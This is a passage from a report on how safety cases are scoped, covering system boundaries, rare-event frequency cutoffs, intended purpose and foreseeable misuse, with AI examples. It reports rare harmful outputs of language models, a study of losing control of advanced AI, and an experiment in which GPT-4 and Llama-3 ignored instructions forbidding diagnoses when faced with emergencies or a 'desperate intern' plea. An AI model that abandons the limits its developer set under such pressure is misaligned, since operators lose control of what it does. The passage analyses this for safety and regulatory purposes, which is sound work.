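One compromise is for each party to write a narrow safety case about what it controls, and for someone to join the cases. This can work only if the parties state what passes between them.

Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool shows that the tool misses no more than 5% of visible tumours. The hospital shows that it scans every referred patient within a week if there are no more than 50 referrals a week. Both arguments are sound. But the tool flags 80 patients a week, so the backlog grows by 30 each week. After ten weeks, 300 patients are waiting, some of them with cancer, and the scanner needs six weeks to scan that many.

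Neither safety case covers this hazard. If the maker also stated how many patients the tool would flag in a hospital of that size, the hospital could compare the number with its limit of 50 and see the problem in advance. Fixing the problem is harder, because if the maker made the tool flag fewer X-rays, it would miss more tumours and might no longer meet the 5% claim. Somebody has to weigh missed tumours against delayed scans, but nobody is assigned that decision in either of the narrow cases.

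The robotaxi that stops in its lane is a more awkward example, because the same action has opposite effects on the two sides of the system boundary. In the developer's analysis, the stop is a safety measure that reduces the risk of a crash, but for the fire department it is an obstruction. A developer could improve the vehicle's own safety figures by making it stop more readily, but every additional stop could delay a fire engine.

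Some hazards appear only when many copies of a system operate together. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that came to a standstill after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. One stationary car is a nuisance, but an earthquake that cut communications could stop many at once, just when ambulances needed the roads. A safety case for a single vehicle does not reveal this hazard, even if it is repeated for every vehicle in the fleet. Greenwell and colleagues describe the fallacy of inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are safe, which includes inferring that a fleet is safe because each vehicle is.

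Reusing a narrow case in a new setting is also risky. Kroll and colleagues recount that when Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. That record may have been good evidence about the tanker, but the airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

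An AI developer can face the same problem inside its own organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to examine how people might lose control of an advanced AI system. One of its hazards is that a developer's safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities. This hazard belongs to neither the model nor the safeguards alone. One team could correctly test the model in March and another the safeguards in June, but a more capable version of the model in September could make the combination unsafe. The remedy in the analysis is a system-level rule to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

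Combining narrow safety cases can be worthwhile, but somebody still has to analyse the whole system. That analysis can be fairly limited if it concentrates on what passes between the parts, what they share, and who bears the side effects of each safety measure. It need not repeat the tests of every component.

### What happens when analysts change the boundary

There is little direct evidence on how much the choice of boundary matters. One of the closest comparisons is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which examines an AI image generator at three points: the preparation of its training data, its integration with other models, and its use by artists. The researchers applied STPA at each point, along with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists the ways each component or step can fail. They found social and ethical hazards by examining processes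 and interactions, even without detailed information about the model. They also warn that results can be "drastically different" depending on the scope.

The six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours each, and the work also included workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 industry experts. These were illustrations, not full safety analyses, but they suggest that an initial analysis of the system beyond the model takes modest effort.

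A safety analysis that includes the people using a system can still exclude known technical hazards. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA to study doctors working with diagnostic AI. They identified five hazards: relying too heavily on the AI, being too reluctant to use it, unclear explanations, poor communication, and a doctor misunderstanding the output. According to their comparison of methods, an established approach to assuring machine learning components gives minimal attention to this interaction. However, they excluded data quality, algorithm failures and imaging equipment from their own analysis, so a hospital that used only their list would miss hazards such as a scanner that produces bad images. They state these exclusions openly, so readers know to look elsewhere for those hazards.

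Two studies from Kenya show how results can differ depending on where the system boundary is drawn. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers checked a language model's advice in 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final medical notes. In 118 visits, the advice fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

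The tool might look dangerous to someone who saw only the review and harmless to someone who saw only the trial. Clinicians did not write every harmful recommendation into the notes, and good advice may have offset some of the bad. The trial could also have missed injuries that were rare or took more than two weeks to appear. A clinic deciding whether to keep the tool should give more weight to the trial, because it measured what happened to patients. The clinic would need the review to find out which recommendations to fix.

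## Frequency cutoffs for rare events

Even after analysts set the system boundary, they have too many possible events to study. A meteorite could strike a reactor, for example, or two unrelated pumps could fail in the same minute. Analysts shorten the list with a frequency cutoff, a probability or rate below which they drop an event. This is an exclusion because it leaves the risk unchanged, and the analyst argues only that the risk is too small to matter.

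Analysts estimate how often the event happens and drop it if the estimate is below the cutoff. For example, suppose that a nuclear plant is near a large airport and that 500,000 flights a year pass over the area, spread evenly across a strip 10 km wide. If aircraft crash once per billion kilometres flown, each kilometre of the strip's length has 5 × 10⁻⁴ crashes a year, and each square kilometre has 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the plant's vulnerable buildings cover 0.04 square kilometres, an aircraft will hit them about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in 500,000 years.

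With a cutoff of 10⁻⁷ per year, the analyst has to keep this event and show how the plant would cope with it. If there were only 20,000 flights a year, the estimate would be 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the analyst could drop the event.

### Cutoffs in use

One of the lowest official cutoffs applies to Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site in Nevada for spent nuclear fuel. Under the US rule, eCFR's *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?*, the Department of Energy (DOE) "shall not include" events with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring.

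Over the first 10,000 years after the site closes, an event just below this cutoff has about one chance in 10,000 of happening. But the department must also project the site's performance over the period of geologic stability, which runs to a million years, using the same cutoff. Over that period, the same event has a nearly 1% chance of happening.

The Yucca Mountain rule also lets the department skip more likely events if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This test depends on consequences, so the department needs at least a rough analysis of what the event would do.

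Aviation's best-known figure is a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses it to define "extremely improbable", the standard that a catastrophic failure condition must meet. Such a condition would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ may pass, because a factor of three can still count as "on the order of".

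This figure is mainly a design target, because a manufacturer has to analyse a failure to show that it meets the figure. It can also work as a cutoff. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers had to assume that further failures would follow the first one in the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable. They had to assume that any single failure would occur, regardless of its probability. The current guidance is nearly as strict about single failures, and under it a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that something is extremely improbable.

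For nuclear plants, cutoffs matter most for external events such as floods, explosions at nearby factories and aircraft crashes. Under its standard review plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts the aircraft hazard at a site if the chance of a crash causing a radioactive release above its dose limits is less than about 10⁻⁷ per year. An applicant can therefore take into account the chance that the building survives a crash, as well as the chance of a crash.

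ISO 26262, the vehicle electronics standard, lets engineers exclude extremely rare situations without setting a numerical cutoff. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous), and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid harm). Together, the ratings determine how rigorous development must be, from A to D, with D the most rigorous. Only the worst rating on all three gives a D, and lowering any one of them by a step gives a C. Exposure runs from E4, for common situations, down to E0, for situations that engineers consider incredible, such as an aircraft landing on the motorway. Engineers don't have to rate an E0 situation any further, but they must record why they put it in that class.

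Cutoffs in different units are hard to compare. The Yucca Mountain figure covers one site for one year, while the FAA's covers one aircraft for one hour. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 9% chance of happening at least once in the life of that fleet. That roughly fits the FAA's verbal definition of a failure that is not expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type.

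### Design-basis events and practical elimination

Nuclear designers also sort events into groups with different rules, so they may exclude an event from one group but still have to include it in another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the current approach in a 2024 safety guide.

Design-basis accidents are those a plant's safety systems must be able to control. Designers derive them from a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe. The plant must withstand each one with little or no release of radioactivity, and without anyone outside the site needing protection. Their expected frequency is typically below one in 100 per reactor per year.

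Rarer or more complicated accidents, including some in which the reactor core melts, are called design extension conditions. Designers must provide for them too, but they can analyse severe accidents with realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones.

That leaves accidents that could release a lot of radioactivity, or release it too early for people to take shelter or leave, and that no reasonably practicable measure could mitigate. Designers have to "practically eliminate" these, and the IAEA asks for much more than a low estimated frequency. The designer should preferably show that the accident is physically impossible, without relying on operators or on equipment that has to switch on. Otherwise, the designer must show with a high level of confidence that the accident is extremely unlikely.

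Meeting a probability target is not enough to show that an accident has been practically eliminated. If the accident would begin with a large pressure vessel bursting, for example, the designer also needs evidence of high quality in the vessel's design, manufacture and operation, including regular inspection. A practically eliminated accident therefore keeps its own claim and supporting evidence in the safety case, while an event that falls below an ordinary cutoff has only a frequency estimate.

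### Splitting a hazard into small pieces

A cutoff applies to each event separately, and the analyst decides what counts as one event. Suppose the analyst at the plant near the airport lists crashes separately for five sizes of aircraft on five flight paths. If the traffic divides equally, each of the 25 events has 20,000 flights a year and a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the cutoff of 10⁻⁷. The analyst can drop all 25, although their combined frequency is still 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 20 times the cutoff.

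An analyst can drop risk through a frequency cutoff without being dishonest. A more detailed analysis divides the risk into narrower, less frequent events, so a careful analyst might drop more of it than a careless one.

Some standards guard against splitting a hazard into many rare scenarios. When designers use probabilities to support a claim of practical elimination, the IAEA wants them to ensure that all accident sequences together stay within any target for large or early releases. ISO 26262 requires engineers to check that a very detailed list of driving situations does not inappropriately lower the rating. "Wet road" is a common situation, but "wet road at night on a bend behind a cyclist" is rare, so a long enough list of such situations could make each one look negligible.

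An older US rule on nuclear waste, reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies its cutoff to "categories of events or processes". A category is harder to split than a single event, but somebody still has to decide how broad each category is.

In aviation, the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from dividing a target accident rate among possible failures. According to Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s, and roughly a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. That is about four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, and the objective became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this target was then divided by 100, on the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident.

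The FAA applies the resulting limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the original objective. The FAA's definition of a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft provides some protection. All the combinations of faults that produce that effect count towards one probability, so a manufacturer can't lower it by listing the causes separately.

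The most direct remedy is to add up the risks. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require a calculation of the whole vehicle's net risk, so the usual practice is to check hazards one at a time. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends but does not require summing the risk over the whole item, which means the vehicle and its supporting infrastructure. Doing so could matter a lot for driverless cars, which Koopman and Widen think may face a "heavy tail", a very large number of different hazards that are each very rare. 10,000 such hazards, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would have a total frequency of 10⁻⁵ per hour, even though each might look too rare to address.

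A sum includes only the hazards that somebody has listed, however, and it is no more accurate than the estimates that go into it.

### When the model is wrong

Nobody can observe a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year directly. The estimate has to come from a model, so Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments applies here too. If an analyst estimates a frequency of 10⁻⁸, but there is a 1% chance that the real frequency is 10⁻⁴, the combined estimate is about 10⁻⁶, which is ten times a cutoff of 10⁻⁷. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the combined estimate.

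Before 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had several tsunami estimates for its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. They show how much can depend on the choice of model.

| Year | Estimated tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Past earthquakes, under a method from Japan's society of civil engineers |
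| 2008 | 15.7 m | A large earthquake on the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer data |

On 11 March 2011, the tsunami reached about 15 m at the plant, where the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 m above sea level. The water knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

The gap between 5.7 m and 15.7 m arises mainly because the civil engineers' method placed great earthquakes only where there was a record of them, and there was no such record for the trench off Fukushima. In July 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along that trench, with a chance of about 20% in the next 30 years. TEPCO's 2008 calculation of 15.7 m assumed such an earthquake off Fukushima. The company treated the result as provisional, asked the civil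 engineers to study the question further, and did not raise the plant's defences in the meantime.

Seismologists disagreed about the government's assumption, and the 2011 earthquake was larger than either model allowed for, so 15.7 m was not obviously the right figure in 2008. But experts took both models seriously, and one of them predicted water well above the plant's ground floor. TEPCO could not have learned this by making the 5.7 m estimate more precise.

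After the accident, the IAEA added requirements for portable power supplies and cooling equipment. Under its guide, when analysts can't be confident about how often a natural hazard of a given size will occur, they should stop trying to match sizes with frequencies. Instead, they should add an adequate margin to the hazard the plant was designed for and check what would happen at that level.

The FAA similarly exempts cabin evacuation equipment from the probability rules because it thinks so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely one is. It instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

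### When a cutoff is sound

The best argument for cutoffs is that they save effort for the hazards that matter more. Suppose a plant has a target of 10⁻⁵ serious accidents a year, and its analysts drop 30 events that each have a frequency below 10⁻⁸ a year. Together they contribute less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 3% of the target. Studying them in detail might take years, and the analysts would probably prevent more accidents by spending that time on more frequent events.

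This argument works only if someone has added up the frequencies of the dropped events. The analysts need a list of those events with an estimate for each, and they need to have grouped similar events before comparing them with the cutoff. The cutoff also has to be well below the target. If it were 10⁻⁶, 30 dropped events could add up to three times the target.

A single frequency cutoff for all events ignores how severe their consequences are. An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year that would kill 100,000 people has the same expected annual death toll as one with a frequency of 10⁻³ per year that would kill one person. The FAA instead sets stricter limits for more severe failures, of the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major ones, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones.

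The analyst should also keep an event if one credible model puts it below the cutoff and another puts it well above. Even a sound estimate can become outdated when conditions change. At the plant with 20,000 flights a year overhead, growth to 30,000 would raise the estimate from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the cutoff, and the analyst would have to put aircraft crashes back into the safety case.

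Even a sound estimate that an event is rare is a poor reason to reject a cheap protective measure. The IAEA makes this point about reactor containment, saying that a low probability of core damage does not excuse designers from considering how to protect the containment if the core is damaged.

### Rare behaviours of AI models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For another model, Phi-4, the share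 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Plain testing is too slow for very rare behaviours. To be 95% confident that a behaviour has a probability below p, a tester must check about 3/p answers without seeing it once. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is about three billion answers.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as 1/10,000. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another AI model to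 judge which answers are harmful.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, extrapolates from a small test to a larger deployment. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a rare behaviour, tracks how the highest probabilities grow as queries are added, and extends the trend. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, which may not hold if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model.

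Estimates near aviation's 10⁻⁹ cutoff exist only for small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reached this level on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of runs gave estimates within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. That is remarkable accuracy for such rare events, but it still allows an error of a factor of 16, so a behaviour with an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸ might really have one of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is on the other side of a 10⁻⁷ cutoff.

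In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating how often a tiny model would choose a particular next word, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Two existing methods frequently returned zero for the rarest events, which is dangerous because an estimate of zero falls below any cutoff. Another method tended to overestimate, which would be the safer mistake in an audit for catastrophic risks.

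The splitting problem also arises with AI models. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5.0 × 10⁻¹². They then tried 25 rewordings that were not designed to trick the model. The worst, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, had a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times as high. The lower figure is probably not very reliable, but even if the true value were 10⁻⁶, the rewording would have made a harmful answer 1,500 times as likely. A developer who treated each wording as a separate event could exclude the original question as too rare and miss the hazard, because users will ask it in many ways.

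How often a rare behaviour occurs also depends on how heavily the system is used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per message would occur two or three times a day.

None of these papers proposes a rate below which a developer could ignore a harmful behaviour. The 2025 versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks do not set one either. Their main thresholds concern what a model can do and how severe the harm could be, not how often a behaviour occurs.

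In practice, the size of a test acts as a cutoff, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries of a certain kind, sampling one answer to each, and sees nothing harmful. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 such queries would have had about a 10% chance of appearing. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's daily messages were of that kind, the behaviour would occur about 250 times a day.

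## Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

Unlike a frequency cutoff, which excludes only rare hazards, a statement of intended purpose can exclude hazards that arise every day, if they arise only when people use the product outside that purpose. Suppose the maker of an insulin pump states that the pump is for adults. The pump's smallest dose is harmless to an adult but could be too much for a small child. If the safety case covers only the intended purpose, the maker can leave this hazard out, even if doctors regularly prescribe the pump to children.

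ISO/IEC defines intended use as use in line with the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of use. The maker therefore sets much of the scope of its own analysis when it writes the user's guide. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, analysts identify the likely users first, then the uses, and then the hazards that arise in those uses. If they leave out a use at the second step, they also leave out its hazards, without having to justify dismissing each one.

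However, analysts must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. If many children need insulin and no smaller pump is on sale, doctors will predictably prescribe the adult one. The maker must then put the hazard back into the analysis and either reduce the risk or show that it is acceptable.

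European machinery law works in the same two stages. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from the German workplace safety body KAN, explains that the risk analysis starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose and that the law then adds predictable misuse. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines misuse almost the same way as ISO/IEC.

Some uses are neither the product's purpose nor misuse. *Guidance use conditions in standards*, from the Czech standards office ÚNMZ, calls these "other expected use" and gives the example of maintaining medical equipment. Changing a pump's battery is not the pump's purpose, but a safety case that ignored battery changes would have an obvious gap.

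### Misuse and abuse

Some cars can steer within their lane on a motorway, and the intended use of such a system requires the driver to watch the road and hold the wheel. A driver who starts reading messages on a phone after a few uneventful weeks is committing foreseeable misuse, and the designers have to consider what the car will do when nobody is looking at the road. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car's sensor detects hands is feature abuse, a deliberate violation of the intended use. ISO 21448, the vehicle standard that covers design limitations, excludes feature abuse.

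Medical device makers have a similar category called abnormal use. The Johner Institute's *Foreseeable misuse, abnormal use* includes sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information in this category. It gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they keep distracting people.

Such a category is reasonable because a maker cannot design against every customer who is determined to defeat its safeguards, and malicious attackers usually belong in a separate security analysis. But deliberate misuse can still be easy to predict. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's published entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* includes a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

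If the respirator gives dozens of false alarms per shift, someone will probably switch the alarms off. The maker could reduce that risk by making the alarms more accurate, so calling the technician's action abnormal would hide a design fault. Similarly, if shops start selling weights made to fit a steering wheel, the carmaker can predict their use about as well as it can predict phone use. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would help with both.

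### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same two ideas. Article 3 defines intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that places it on the market) to manage the risks of both.

Article 9 does not apply yet. Providers were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as some biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A model of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly.

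Under the 2026 regulation, a system's classification can also depend on how the provider describes it. AI software inside a regulated product, such as a lift, can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Software qualifies if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies, regardless of its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that a provider describes as saving energy would not meet the first test, but it would still be a safety component if a fault in it could open the lift doors between floors.

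### Who decides what a product is for

Under US law, a product can be a medical device if it is "intended for use in" diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate most language models as devices because they come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice.

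The position in Europe is similar. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, language models intended to influence clinical decisions fall under existing medical device rules. For these models, EU and UK rules require evidence of safety and performance, and control over later changes. General-purpose models come with disclaimers against such use, but the public increasingly uses them this way.

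A stated purpose has much more effect for a chatbot than for an insulin pump. The pump is a medical device whichever patients its maker intends it for, so the maker still has to consider foreseeable misuse. A disclaimer can keep the chatbot out of device regulation altogether, and then its developer has no duty under the device rules to consider misuse, however predictable.

Regulators can check a maker's statement of intended purpose against its marketing. *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) advises companies that sell wellness products to review their "claims, labels, and marketing" so that they refer to general wellness rather than particular diseases. This advice is sensible if regulators read advertisements as well as disclaimers, but a company can follow it by rewriting a web page, without changing the product or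 how customers use it.

Another approach is to look at what the product does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that act like therapists and concludes that these models should be regulated as medical devices. It cites documented harms, including suicides. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, already includes diagnosis from symptoms. If they are right, the FDA could regulate it without a new theory of misuse, because people who ask it for a diagnosis are using it as intended.

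ISO/IEC also says that writers of standards should consider uses that are predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population", even if nobody intended them. The guide acknowledges that many suppliers think their customers use products wrongly, but says designers should still take known behaviour into account. Observed use is the most reliable of these tests for finding hazards, since people come to harm through what they do with a product. It is less useful for deciding in advance which law applies, because a new product has no users to observe.

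### Telling a chatbot what it is for

A developer might try to enforce the intended purpose by telling the model to keep to it. Weissman and colleagues tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They instructed each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, so it could support a health professional's judgement but must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in an emergency.

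They then made three requests in each of five medical fields. The first asked for advice on preventive care. The second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, the user claimed to be a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each request five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions.

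The table shows how often the models broke the rules by giving the kind of output that would make software a medical device.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models kept to their purpose when little was at stake but often abandoned it in an emergency. Adding the examples did not help overall. With the intern's plea, adding them increased the number of Llama-3 answers that broke the rules from 9 in 25 to 19 in 25. Users did not need a trick either, since GPT-4 broke the rules more often in response to the plain emergency than to the plea.

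These percentages are out of date for current models, which may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also replaced the 2022 guidance that the rules came from. The experiment still shows that a purpose written into a model's instructions is a safeguard that needs testing, and that testing it only on routine questions would have been misleading.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. But much of the other advice was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose. A chatbot that refused to mention naloxone would stay within its stated purpose even though the person who overdosed might die. Restricting a product to its intended purpose can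 therefore create a hazard, and a safety case that covers only the intended purpose would also miss that hazard.

### Disclaimers and what people do

Disclaimers have become rarer in chatbots' answers. EMARKETER summarises a study that put medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to 1% in 2025. DeepSeek's model gave none, and GPT-4.5 and Grok gave none when analysing medical images. The researchers did not count simple advice to see a doctor, so users may have received more caution than these figures suggest. Developers can also put disclaimers in their terms of use, but few people are likely to think of those when they ask about chest pain.

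Meanwhile, people do use these models for medicine, including some doctors. In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described asking language models for diagnoses they might have missed. They typically worked out their own ideas first and then used the model as a second opinion. The interviews are enough to show that this use is predictable, though not how common it is. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so Americans who want this kind of help have to get it from products that the FDA has not assessed for that purpose.

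Even a prominent disclaimer would be weak protection. ISO/IEC ranks safe design first among safety measures, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. Information must not substitute for the other two, because people may not follow it. As with the insulin pump's allergy warning, a developer that wanted credit for a disclaimer would need evidence that it works. For example, a trial could compare how soon people called a doctor with and without the disclaimer.

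### What regulators propose

The FDA has not settled how to treat health chatbots. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on clinical decision support software and on wellness products. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the changes as a relaxation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that they were not a fundamental shift, since many existing policies on decision support remain. The FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as helping AI innovation, though *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI.

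In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and took comments until 19 October. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the paper identifies unclear boundaries of intended use as one of the risks.

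This approach would give more weight to what software does, but only once the software counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper leaves open which software qualifies. The FDA's paper also expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model would therefore have to show that the tool is safe, but the same model might need no such evidence if it were offered to the public as a general chatbot.

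Some commenters want to move that boundary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part test but wants "device" to exclude any software outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

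### When there is no single purpose

Developers of general-purpose models can reply that they cannot analyse every use. The same model may draft a contract and discuss a rash, and new ways of prompting it or connecting it to other software can create uses that did not exist when it was released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also describes methods for anticipating misuse of such models as immature. However, it finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, even though listing them is much easier than analysing them all.

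One response is to assess broad competence instead of a single use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes an FDA idea to evaluate generative AI devices partly the way clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, which doesn't involve examining them on every patient they might meet. Weissman and colleagues similarly raise the possibility of authorising "generalized" decision support, though they say the best way to assess such a broad system's safety is unknown.

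The developers' reply is strongest before release, when they have to guess what people will do, and much weaker afterwards. Once developers learn that people have misused a product in a particular way, they can no longer call that misuse unforeseeable. They should add it to the hazard log with an estimate of how often it happens and how much harm it could do. They may still conclude that the risk is acceptable or that another safeguard would cost too much, but they have to argue for that conclusion.

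The EU has written something close to this into law for one kind of harm. The 2026 regulation adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system for that purpose, or for another purpose if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct "observed or reported misuse". A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by stating that its image generator is for advertising.

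The word "reported" matters because if only a developer's own observations counted, it could protect itself by never studying how people use its model. Reports from users, journalists and researchers make this harder. For health chatbots, the published evidence of medical use is already enough that any developer should include that use in its hazard log, regardless of any disclaimer.

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on how it releases the model. A company that runs its own chatbot can monitor conversations, within the limits of privacy law, and change the safeguards for everyone at once, but a developer that lets people download a model cannot see what they do with it or recall the copies. The EU regulation accounts for this difference by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. This is fair to the developer, but the risk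 from downloaded copies remains. The safety case should include that risk before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish the model.

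## Operational design domains in automated driving

The intended use of a driverless car can be specified in much more detail than that of an insulin pump, down to the streets, the hours and how hard it may be raining. These conditions make up the car's operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's standard J3016, the source of most of the industry's vocabulary, defines the ODD as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function, which can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic.

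The car's safety case then covers only the conditions in its operational design domain (ODD). A patient can read the pump's user guide and stay within its limits, but a robotaxi passenger cannot keep the car within its ODD, so the car or the company that runs it has to.

### Writing an ODD

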